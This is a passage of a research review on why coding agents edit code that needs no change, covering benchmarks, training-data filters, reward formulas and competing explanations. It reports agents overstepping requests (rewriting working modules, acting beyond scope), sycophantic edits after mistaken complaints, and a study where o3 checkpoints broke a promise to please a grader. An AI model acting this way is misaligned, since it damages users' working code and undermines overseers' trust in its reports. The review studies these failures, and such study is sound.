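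On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation another 13%. Outside test files, the ratio was only 1.09. Comparing total patch sizes would therefore have treated the agents' added tests as unneeded edits.

However, 89% of the 3,559 unneeded units checked changed the program's behaviour, for instance by suppressing an error on a similar input. Another model checked them by writing short scripts that called the changed code with and without each unit. For 35% of the units checked, the developers' fix behaved like the agent's full patch, so the agent had probably done something useful that the tests didn't cover. For 45%, the developers' fix behaved like the agent's patch without the unit, so the unit had changed the behaviour in a way that nobody had asked for.

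Whether agents or developers score higher depends on how these cases are counted. If a unit also counts as needed when the developers' fix behaves the same way, developers score 0.970 and agents 0.925. That rule favours developers because their patch always matches itself, so every developer unit that changes behaviour counts as needed. If any change in behaviour counts as needed, agents score 0.978 and developers 0.970, but unrequested changes then count as needed too. The safest reading is that most models write about as much surplus code as the developers do, with the Gemini Flash models as the clearest exceptions.

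Very little of the unneeded code is left over from debugging. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units came from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem, while 83% came from steps in which it was writing what it presented as the fix. Most of the unneeded code is therefore harder to remove than stray print statements would be. Goel and colleagues tried asking the model to audit its patch and pruning units as long as the available tests still passed, but both methods sometimes removed code that was needed.

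Results are less favourable in studies of smaller tasks. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in short reference solutions so that they knew the smallest possible repair. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often rewrote far more than necessary. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that, on narrow coding tasks, agents altered code they were meant to preserve in up to 21.5% of cases. The difference may be partly due to the standard of comparison. Developers' patches also contain code that the tests don't require, so an agent can match them and still change much more than the minimum.

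### Economical fixes and unnecessary ones

This result is compatible with FixedBench because Goel and colleagues studied only successful patches for tasks that required a change. When a bug report is stale, no code change is needed, so any edit to executable code is a failure. An agent that always made exactly one small code change would score perfectly on necessity when the bug was real and fail every task in FixedBench.

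GPT-5.3 Codex appears in both studies. It edited at least a third of the already-fixed repositories that Gloaguen and colleagues gave it. In a supplementary check on SWE-bench Pro, the tests needed 59.7% of its code units on average, compared with 48.1% of the developers'. The developers' patches are a weak standard, since the tests leave more than half of their code unexercised, but the comparison gives no sign that GPT-5.3 Codex edits finished code because it generally writes more code than needed.

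Newer models show the same split when they review sound code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked agents to review pull requests, fix any problems the changes introduced and keep the edits minimal. Five of the pull requests had no planted defect, and each model reviewed each of them five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of these runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 also changed the code in every run, editing it in 80% and deleting the new feature in the rest.

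Sonnet 5.5 had one of the highest necessity scores in Goel and colleagues' study, 0.929. It makes few unnecessary edits when fixing a bug, yet it found something to change in every clean pull request. It was asked to fix "any problems", which allowed for there being none, but it was not told that leaving the code alone would be a good result.

Five pull requests is a very small sample, and the agents had no tools for compiling the code or running tests. Wynter also wrote the clean changes, and a strict reviewer might have found real shortcomings in them. None of the agents edited the code when an external checker, which Wynter's company sells, had reported nothing to fix. This result is less impressive because their instructions in those runs were to fix the checker's findings, and there were none.

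### Complaints about code that works

Some users wrongly insist that working code is broken. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), simulated users made such complaints during coding sessions without naming a case that failed. Four Gemini models edited source files after 56 to 80% of the complaints.

The edits broke much less than those rates suggest. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited after 80% of the mistaken complaints in one benchmark, but broke a previously met requirement in only 5% of cases. The model ended up passing only 55% of the tasks, so the work was often unfinished and some of the edits may have been worthwhile.

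The rate of unnecessary edits fell to between 23% and 50% when the agents recorded what they had checked, and how sure they were, before reading the complaint. In a separate experiment on finished reports, writing the same record after reading the complaint helped much less. A bug report usually arrives before the agent has checked anything, so an agent handling a stale report has no earlier conclusion to defend.

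### Instruction files that no longer match the code

Many projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that explains how to build the project and which conventions to follow. These files go out of date as the code changes. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might specify `print` where every module used `logging`. An agent then had to add a feature from a request that didn't mention conventions.

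Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs. Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from existing Python files. The median rewrite removed 198 lines from nine files. When they restored the project's original tests, those tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one, the agent had replaced a class called `Column` with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import it. These edits broke working code, whereas FixedBench offers no evidence that unneeded edits break anything.

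Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, never rewrote existing code. It mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but the code it added usually followed the outdated file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two runs.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With this sentence, the rewrites stopped and all 160 runs passed their tests.

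Their explanation is that the harness presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The explanation fits the finding that both agents preferred the file to the code. It doesn't explain why only Codex rewrote working modules, because both harnesses present the file as an instruction, and Claude Code's does so more forcefully.

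The agents' edits were also more excusable than they would be with a stale bug report, because the project's file did ask for the other convention. A new employee might reasonably wonder whether the team wanted the old code converted, but a careful one would ask before converting nine files as part of an unrelated feature. In both situations, the agent changes working code because it relies on an outdated description of that code.

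### Questions that ask for no change

A question about how code works is the clearest case for leaving the code alone. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 questions that developers asked in the discussion forums of 50 projects. It uses the term "edit bias" for answers that propose new code or configuration when the model should have investigated the existing design.

To measure edit bias, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash sort answers that scored below 60% into five kinds of failure, then checked by hand the ones it labelled as edit bias. The label applied to 10.4% of GPT-5.2's low-scoring answers, 13.0% of Claude's and 24.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The manual check could remove false labels but could not find cases that Gemini 3 Flash had labelled as another kind of failure.

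These are shares of failures, not of all answers. GPT-5.2 answered 26.0% of the questions perfectly and Gemini 3 Pro 17.6%. Even if every other answer had scored below 60%, edit bias would account for at most about 8% of GPT-5.2's answers and about 20% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

RepoProbe is also weak evidence about unneeded edits, because the models wrote answers and changed no files. In its main example, a user asked for a setting to choose where log files are saved. The underlying problem was that Windows blocked the program from creating a symbolic link, a kind of pointer to a file. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting, whereas the maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it. Both solutions require changing the code, so GPT-5.2's mistake was to propose the wrong change.

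Lim and Neo (2026) tested this more directly in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had another model play the user and ask only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the simulated user asked why the agent had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the run fail. Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files.

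The count includes edits to comments and documentation. A person who reviewed ten of the transcripts disagreed with the automated judge only about such edits, and the weighted results suggest that only about 55% of the flagged sessions changed the program itself. That would put Kimi K3 at roughly 17 in 100, although ten transcripts are too few for a reliable correction. The edits were also partly excusable, because the agents were continuing sessions in which an agent had written all the code, and "why is this slow?" can be a polite request to make it faster.

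In ordinary use, developers complain about agents that go beyond the request. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 10.2% of these episodes, or about eight per 100 sessions, the agent had acted beyond the stated scope. Some of those actions weren't code edits, and the count leaves out extra edits that developers accepted, reverted without comment or never noticed.

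### Which requests lead to unneeded edits

Agents seem most likely to make unneeded edits when a request suggests that something may be wrong but nothing is, as with a stale report, a mistaken complaint or a review of sound code. They make fewer when asked questions, though models differ widely. Outdated instructions led one of two agents to rewrite working code. When the bug is real, most of the code that agents write is needed, and most models add about as little unnecessary code as human developers do. The rates come from different models and prompts, so they support only a rough ordering. Even so, the pattern reflects a specific weakness, which is that agents rarely conclude that there is nothing to fix. A general habit of writing too much code would not produce it.

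## How training on tasks that need a change could teach agents to edit

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents rarely conclude there is nothing to fix because training seldom rewarded that conclusion. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) had already raised a similar worry about an agent they trained. They wrote that rewarding only success encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", and that agents in real use must recognise when to abstain. They were thinking of bugs the agent probably can't fix, but an agent with that habit would also submit a patch when there is no bug.

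### Where the training tasks come from

Stale reports drop out before reinforcement learning begins, when developers collect tasks and discard those whose tests don't fail at the start.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-rebench* from about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. They filtered these much as SWE-bench's builders had, requiring changes to both tests and other code, which left about 153,400. They then ran the tests and kept only tasks with at least one test that failed before the developers' change and passed after it. If an issue that needed no code change got through the first filter, its tests would already pass at the start, so the second filter would remove it.

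Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, took projects whose tests mostly passed, planted bugs in them, and had a language model write a report for each bug. They kept a bug only if it broke at least one passing test. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, started from individual commits and, when a commit had no tests, generated tests that failed before the commit and passed after it.

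| Dataset | Source of the tasks | Condition for keeping a task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | Merged pull requests | A test fails before the fix and passes after it | 21,336 |
| SWE-smith | Bugs planted in working code | The bug breaks a passing test | 50,137 |
| R2E-Gym | Commits | A test fails before the commit and passes after it | 8,135 |

None of the three sources contains a task where the right answer is to change nothing. Combining them doesn't add any, because all three use the same filter. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) describes CoderForge, a collection of agent runs whose 51,000 tasks all come from these three sources.

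SWE-smith could have included tasks that need no change with little extra work. It started with a working version of each project and then planted a bug, so pairing the bug report with the earlier version would give a stale report, where the correct answer is to change nothing. In one of its methods, a model rewrote a function from its header and documentation, and only 35% of the rewrites broke a test. SWE-smith discarded the rest. Some of those surely had bugs that the tests missed, but many must have been correct.

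### What an empty patch earns

The filter fixes the reward for an empty patch in advance. A task enters the dataset only if the reference tests $T^*$ fail on the starting code $R$. An empty patch $\emptyset$ leaves the code as it was, so

$$\mathrm{exec}(T^*, R \circ \emptyset) = \mathrm{exec}(T^*, R) = F,$$

and the reward is zero. This is true of every task in the dataset, whatever the agent's reasons for stopping. The only exception would be a test that sometimes passes by luck, and Golubev and colleagues ran each test 50 times to remove those.

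Most reward schemes give an empty patch the same score as a wrong one, but some give it a lower score. The table leaves out other bonuses and penalties, such as those for the length of the run.

| Reward scheme | Bug fixed | Wrong patch | Empty patch | Run not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM* | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
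| Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* | 10 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In the last of these schemes, a wrong edit scores higher than no edit, and Sun and colleagues report the share of runs that modify the repository as one of their measures of progress. *ExecCritic* (2026), a system for training agents to repair code, gives 0.1 to a usable patch that fails its test and 0 to an invalid submission. If an empty patch counts as invalid, a failed edit scores higher than no edit there too.

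Shum and colleagues add a score between 0 and 1 from a second model, trained on examples to recognise successful runs. This model probably still gives an empty patch a low score, because its examples came from the same kinds of dataset and used test results as labels, so every run that ended without an edit counted as a failure.

An earlier system, SWE-RL, used no tests. According to Yang and colleagues, it rewarded superficial similarity between the text of the model's patch and the developers' patch. A standard measure of such similarity is

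$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ the total number of characters in both patches. An empty patch matches nothing and scores zero, while an edit that shares a few words with the developers' fix earns something even if it fixes nothing. On tasks that need a change, this reward therefore favours editing at least as strongly as tests do. But it would behave better on an already-fixed task. The developers' patch for that task is empty, so any edit would score zero, and an empty patch would score one under the usual convention that two empty texts are identical.

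Many developers also train models to imitate successful runs, either before reinforcement learning or instead of it. Yang and colleagues used 5,016 such runs, Jain and colleagues 3,321, and Golubev and colleagues 6,548. Each run had to pass tests that failed at the start, so each contains an edit. A model can therefore see thousands of examples before reinforcement learning begins without seeing one that finishes with no change.

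### One update, worked through

Golubev and colleagues used a group-relative method, which compares attempts at the same task with one another. For an attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the steps in that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

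An agent might attempt the same bug eight times, producing four correct fixes, three wrong patches and one empty patch. If the reward is 1 for a fix and 0 otherwise, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of $(1-0.5)/0.5 = +1$, and the empty patch gets $(0-0.5)/0.5 = -1$.

The wrong patches also get −1, so this update penalizes the empty patch no more than a wrong one. But the seven attempts that edited have an average advantage of $(4-3)/7 \approx +0.14$, compared with −1 for the attempt that didn't, so the update makes editing more likely relative to stopping. The −1 also applies to everything the agent did before it stopped, including any attempt to reproduce the bug.

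The penalty for an empty patch is largest on easy tasks. With $k$ successes among eight attempts, its advantage is

$$A_{\text{empty}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{8-k}},$$

which is about −0.38 when one attempt succeeds and −2.65 when seven do. If none succeeds, all eight rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn from the task.

That case is common. Of the 45,769 CoderForge tasks that Al-Haque and Johnson studied, with up to eight attempts each, the agent solved 49.8% on every attempt and 32.5% on none. The remaining 17.7% had mixed results, and only those could have produced an update under a reward of 1 or 0.

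Sun and colleagues' scale changes this. If seven attempts submit wrong patches and the eighth submits an empty one, each wrong patch gets a reward of 0 and the empty patch gets −1. Ignoring the smaller rewards for individual steps, each wrong patch then has an advantage of +0.38 and the empty patch has −2.65, so the model learns to edit even though none of its edits worked.

Penalties for long runs can have the opposite effect and reward empty patches. Golubev and colleagues subtracted up to one point from attempts that took too many steps. If four wrong attempts run to the limit and score −1, while three shorter ones and the empty patch score 0, the empty patch gets an advantage of +1. This would teach the agent to give up early on hard bugs rather than to recognise that a bug is gone. Before the second stage of training, the researchers removed tasks that the model had never solved, so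 groups with no successful attempts should have become rarer.

This depends on the model sometimes submitting an empty patch during training, because an update can only discourage what the model tries. At least some models do so often. When Sun and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Verified, it made a submission in 75.2% of runs but modified the repository in only 62.6%, which implies roughly one run in eight ended with an empty patch.

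### Why the argument falls short of a proof

If the bug is always present in training, an agent that always edits earns the same reward as one that edits only when it finds the bug, provided the second agent's checks are perfect. Both edit every time, so training doesn't favor either behavior. How a trained agent would treat a report of a bug that has already been fixed then depends on what it learned elsewhere.

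Real checks sometimes miss bugs. Let $s$ be the chance that an edit fixes a real bug, and $m$ the chance that the check misses one. An agent that always edits gets an average reward of $s$, while an agent that edits only when its check finds a bug gets $(1-m)s$. With $s = 0.7$ and $m = 0.05$, the rewards are 0.70 and 0.665. The gap is small, but it always favors the agent that always edits, and reinforcement learning can exploit small, consistent differences over thousands of tasks.

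The agent could close the gap by checking more carefully, which would be good. It could also keep checking but ignore a negative result. Reproducing a bug helps an agent find the cause, so an agent that reproduces first and then edits regardless may well get more reward in training than either of the other two. On a stale report, it would find no bug and change the code anyway. Sonnet 4.6 did this in at least 14% of FixedBench runs when told to reproduce the bug and fix it, although that doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

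### Why adding already-fixed tasks isn't enough

Adding training tasks whose bug the developers have already fixed may not teach an agent to leave working code alone. An empty patch would pass the tests and earn a full reward, but so would any edit that doesn't change the tested behaviour. If all eight attempts at a task pass, all eight advantages are zero, and the agent learns nothing from that task about whether to edit.

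Training would penalize only edits that break something. If an edit to correct code has a 5% chance of failing a test, then eight editing attempts all pass about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). When one fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven harmless edits get +0.38 each, so the agent would mainly learn to edit safely.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) calls a wrong patch that gets full reward a false positive. The paper discusses weak tests that miss faulty code, but a harmless, unneeded edit would be rewarded even if the tests were perfect.

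Filtering by difficulty would also tend to remove already-fixed tasks, which look extremely easy because doing nothing solves them. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, keeps tasks within a target range of difficulty because tasks the model always solves carry little information. Golubev and colleagues likewise dropped tasks that their model solved too often.

### When an edit pays

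A penalty for unneeded edits would change the incentive, and a short calculation shows by how much. The calculation is original rather than taken from the literature. Let $p$ be the agent's belief that the bug remains, $s$ the chance that its edit fixes a real bug, $d$ the chance that an edit breaks correct code, and $c$ the penalty for an edit to code that was already correct. The expected rewards are

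$$E[\text{edit}] = ps + (1-p)(1-d-c), \qquad E[\text{abstain}] = 1-p.$$

Editing pays when the first exceeds the second, which means $ps > (1-p)(d+c)$, or

$$p > \frac{d+c}{s+d+c}.$$

With $s = 0.7$, $d = 0.05$ and no penalty, the threshold is $0.05/0.75 \approx 0.07$, so an agent that is 90% sure the bug is gone should still edit, because the remaining 10% chance is above the threshold. A penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold to $0.55/1.25 = 0.44$.

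The values of $s$ and $d$ are only illustrative, but the threshold is low without a penalty regardless of their exact values. This is because an unneeded edit barely reduces the agent's reward, while a missed bug loses all of it.

The threshold also shows how many already-fixed tasks the training would need. Assume that the agent's check never reports a bug that isn't there and misses 5% of real ones. If 10% of the tasks are already fixed and the check finds no bug, the chance that one remains is

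$$p = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1} \approx 0.31.$$

Without a penalty, the agent gets more reward by editing, even after this careful check. About 41% of the tasks would have to be already fixed for trusting the check to bring more reward. With a penalty of 0.5, about 6% would be enough. If the training contains no already-fixed tasks, the penalty never applies and so has no effect.

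A large penalty also discourages needed edits when bugs are hard to fix. In FixedBench's experiment with wrong earlier fixes, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 29.3% of runs and resolved the issue in 8.7%, so about 30% of the runs with an edit succeeded. With $s = 0.3$ and a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.65, so an agent that was 60% confident a bug remained would earn more by leaving the code alone. The penalty therefore has to reflect how much worse an unneeded edit is than a missed bug, which is a judgment about the software that can't be made from the training data.

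### What developers disclose about their training

At least some of the developers who describe their methods still used the filter in 2026. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers pull requests in 18 programming languages and keeps a task only if its tests fail on the original code and pass after the developers' patch. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks with some tests that must go from failing to passing and others that must keep passing.

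These models learn more than code repair. KAT-Coder's developers also trained separate versions on tool use, terminal work, web coding and general knowledge, then combined them. Some of those tasks might reward restraint, and the habit might carry over to bug reports. Solar's developers put particular weight on runs in which the agent tests its work before declaring it complete. Such testing helps with real bugs, but when a bug report is stale, a test after the edit comes too late to prevent the unneeded change.

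Leading laboratories don't publish the full mix of tasks they train on. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers training data and process in less than a page. Any of these laboratories may already train on stale reports, and may or may not penalize unneeded edits.

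The evidence is somewhat better for open-weight models. Shum and colleagues, several of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, name Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as models trained with test-based feedback. A later Qwen model edited already-fixed code in FixedBench, as did Claude and GPT models. The training tasks for Claude and GPT are unknown, so the claim that they were trained mostly on tasks requiring a change remains an inference from public datasets.

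## Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

Gloaguen and colleagues write that agents' readiness to edit "likely stems" from reinforcement-learning post-training, in which most tasks require a change. ETH SRI are more confident in their blog post, where they say, without citing a source, that models have seen millions of bug-fixing runs and earned rewards for producing patches.

The researchers tested only finished models. They didn't compare checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) or models trained on different mixes of tasks, so their results show that agents make unneeded edits, but not which stage of training is responsible. The claim that reinforcement learning is the cause is based on what public training data look like and on some observations about the finished models that other explanations also fit.

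### Other explanations

| Explanation | Why the agent would edit working code | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on tasks that need a change | Only attempts with an edit ever earned a reward | Abstention falls during this training, and falls less if the tasks include some that need no change |
| Preference training | Human raters preferred answers that went along with the request | Abstention falls during preference training |
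| Imitation of human commits and example runs | Nearly every example ends in a change | The model already edits fixed code before any reinforcement learning |
| Literal obedience | The report says there is a bug, and the agent takes that as given | The wording of the request matters even when the evidence stays the same |
| Weak verification | The agent doesn't find out that the bug is gone | Clearer evidence raises abstention, and agents that notice the fix stop |

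Gloaguen and colleagues mention a version of the preference-training explanation, which they call "task-level sycophancy". In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that rewarding agreement with users also teaches an agent to go ahead with tasks it should question. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning too, so the dispute is mainly about which rewards caused the unneeded code changes.

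These explanations can also be true together. Literal obedience and weak verification describe what goes wrong during a run, and training could have produced either. For example, if the bug was present in every training task, the agent was never rewarded for discovering that a bug was gone.

### Permission to abstain and extra reasoning

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents abstained much more often when the prompt presented abstention as a success. They infer that the agents had learned to equate success with producing a patch. But agents that just follow instructions literally would behave the same way, since the longer prompt includes instructions for when the bug is absent and the bare report doesn't.

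If training did create a habit of editing, one sentence in the prompt suppressed most of it. Under the abstain-or-fix prompt, the number of runs in which Sonnet 4.6 recognised the existing fix almost exactly matched the number in which it abstained. If these were mostly the same runs, the agent nearly always stopped once it knew the bug was gone, and most of its remaining errors came from failing to establish that the bug was already fixed.

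Reasoning effort appears to have only a weak effect, though this is uncertain. That is some evidence against weak verification as the cause, because an agent that thinks for longer has more chances to run a check. It doesn't favour reinforcement learning over sycophancy or literal obedience, since none of these gives much reason to expect more thinking to help.

### The comparison with BullshitBench

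ETH SRI reported that how often models left already fixed code unchanged correlated more closely with their scores on BullshitBench than with their coding ability. BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. Three judge models grade each answer. According to Arena, a platform for comparing models, a model earns the top mark only if it identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage with it.

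ETH SRI did not give a correlation, and the scores Arena published match the results on fixed code only loosely. Sonnet 4.6 scored 91% and was in the leading group on fixed code, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48% and were not. However, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 78%, the best result outside Anthropic, and was not in the leading group, while GLM-5 was.

The match is even weaker in the later paper, which doesn't repeat the comparison. No OpenAI model scored above 48% on BullshitBench, yet GPT-5.4 mini abstained almost as often as Sonnet 4.6 when given only the bug report. When the prompt explicitly asked for an edit, the gap between the two models grew from 4.5 points to 20. Willingness to push back may therefore matter mainly when the prompt tells the agent to make an edit. The blog's baseline prompt seems to have worked like such an instruction, which could explain why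 the pattern appeared there.

Literal obedience and preference training would explain this somewhat better than reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Pushback also rose across model generations, from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning over the same period. Even if reinforcement learning discourages pushback, other parts of training can evidently outweigh that effect.

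A model that always declines would do well on both benchmarks, since all of BullshitBench's questions are nonsense and all the bugs in FixedBench's main test are already fixed. Scores on the two could therefore be correlated because some models decline more often than others, even if they are no better at judging when to decline.

That leaning varies a lot among newer models. *DoGBench* (2026) asked agents to decide whether documentation needed a patch in 117 cases, of which 35 needed none. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly decided against a patch in 48.6% of those 35 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 85.7%, but Opus also missed 20.7% of the needed updates, compared with 4.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In signal detection terms, the two models were about equally good at telling when a patch was needed ($d'$ of 1.6 and 1.9), but differed greatly in their leaning toward patching ($c$ of 0.85 and −0.1).

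The sample is small, and documentation isn't executable code. Still, both models come from companies that use reinforcement learning heavily, so its use alone doesn't determine how readily a model makes changes.

### What an older model can show

Wang-Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from 2024, often damaged correct programs. This does not establish that unneeded edits came before reinforcement learning on coding tasks. "Instruct" means that the developers had already trained the model to follow instructions, and that stage often includes preference training or other reinforcement learning. Measuring the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning would require a checkpoint from an earlier stage.

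The experiment gives more evidence about the effect of the request. The same model damaged correct programs more than four times as often when the prompt asked for the single most important bug as when it asked for a corrected version of the whole program. Training therefore can't explain the difference. Asking for the most important bug suggests that there is one, although the edit format may also have mattered.

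### Abstention before and after reinforcement learning

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models leave already-fixed code alone before and after reinforcement learning. The closest matched comparison on code comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to repair short programs. They measured how much each repair changed beyond the smallest known fix, as a fraction of the program's length. The average excess was 0.189 when the reward depended only on correctness and 0.050 when it also penalised unnecessary edits. The model trained with the penalty also fixed slightly more bugs, 78.2% compared with 73.5%.

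The reward can evidently change how much a model edits. But every program in the experiment contained a bug, so the experiment didn't test whether the model changes code that needs no change. The comparison also leaves out the model's score before training, so it can't show whether rewarding correctness alone made the model edit more.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce editing. *CROCODIL* (2026) reports that a version of Olmo3 7B trained with reinforcement learning made smaller edits than the base model, including on tasks where both models succeeded. Anyone who attributes unneeded edits to reinforcement learning therefore has to identify which behaviour the reward favoured.

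#### Unanswerable questions

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from mathematics. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four models on competition problems, then tested them on questions with missing or contradictory information. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. When 10% of the training problems were replaced with unanswerable ones, it refused 85%. Its accuracy on a set of ordinary school problems was 85% after training with the unanswerable problems and 90% after training without them.

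This is close to the experiment needed to test the claim about coding agents, and the result is what we would expect if the claim were true. But two differences make it risky to apply the result to coding agents.

Adding 10% no-change tasks to a coding mix might have much less effect than adding unanswerable questions did, partly because of the reward. A made-up answer to an unanswerable question earned nothing, whereas a harmless edit to code that was already fixed would still pass the tests and be rewarded.

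Shi and colleagues' models also responded less to permission to abstain than coding agents did. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but after training on answerable problems alone, the models rarely did so. Coding agents abstained much more often once they had permission, so their tendency to edit may be easier to override or have a different cause.

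*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, a family of open models. Abstention on unanswerable questions mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and during preference training. It fell after reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions with checkable answers. This is evidence for reinforcement learning and against preference training as the cause, at least for this family. Supervised fine-tuning had a more mixed effect, because it sharply reduced abstention on questions whose context lacked key details.

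The study's best-known figure, an average 24% drop in abstention, is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. It comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, so imitation can reduce abstention too, although the models they imitated may have passed on habits from their own training.

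*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models abstained less well than their instruction-tuned counterparts. It attributes the gap to reasoning fine-tuning, which can include both imitation and reinforcement learning. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention, which again suggests that the choice of reward matters.

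Some of these models showed signs of detecting that they should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning that expressed uncertainty but still ended in a definite answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but do not act on the difference. This resembles the FixedBench runs in which Sonnet 4.6 recognised an existing fix and edited the code anyway, though those runs were a minority of the failures.

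#### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that attributed opposite preferences to the grader, the process that scores the model's work. If the copies then behaved differently, the model was acting on its beliefs about the grader.

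In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Later checkpoints also sided more with the grader across 14 coding evaluations, which averaged results for three style choices, including defensive coding, a common kind of surplus code.

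The study didn't measure unneeded edits. This kind of training could make a model edit more if it predicts that its grader will reward a patch, but should make it abstain more if it predicts the opposite. From this result, we would expect training to make models more sensitive to what seems to count as success, which fits the large effect of the abstain-or-fix prompt.

An agent's guess about how it will be graded could also explain some of the edits it makes after noticing that a bug is already fixed. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* recounts a case from the coding company Cursor in which an agent couldn't reproduce a 2019 bug in the command-line tool jq because its environment already contained the fix. The agent concluded that the bug was gone and that it was probably being evaluated, then searched for the existing fix. FixedBench might prompt the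 same guess, since its tasks come from a well-known benchmark in which every problem needs a patch.

Fu mainly complains that coding agents in reinforcement learning often stop too early, after writing a few easy tests and passing them. Fu gives no data, but the observation fits poorly with any theory in which this training simply makes agents do more. It fits better with FixedBench's results on wrongly fixed code, where both models usually made no edit.

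Reinforcement learning on tasks that always need a change probably contributes to unneeded edits. It gives agents an incentive to edit, and similar training reduced abstention in mathematics. But there is little evidence that it is the main cause in coding agents, and weak verification explains more of the failures that researchers have observed directly.

### Whether evaluation rewards proceeding

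Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that even if training didn't favour agents that press ahead, developers would. They call this incentive "compliance bias" and trace it to benchmarks and product metrics as well as training. In AgentBench's database tasks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checks it. In WebArena, a test of web navigation, extra checks can use up the step limit and make the agent fail the task. Companies that track completion rates and the number of turns per task create the same incentive.

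A benchmark can influence a model only through developers' decisions. For example, a laboratory might choose between checkpoints by their SWE-bench scores, which could favor agents that make unnecessary edits. GPT-5.4 mini scored best on real bugs and worst on already fixed code when the prompt asked for an edit. A developer who looked only at resolution rates would have preferred the agent with that prompt.

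The gain on real bugs may have been due to chance, though, and the argument about benchmarks is based on incentives, not measured changes in models. Still, a balanced training mix might not be enough if developers then select models on tasks that always require action.

### An experiment that could settle the question

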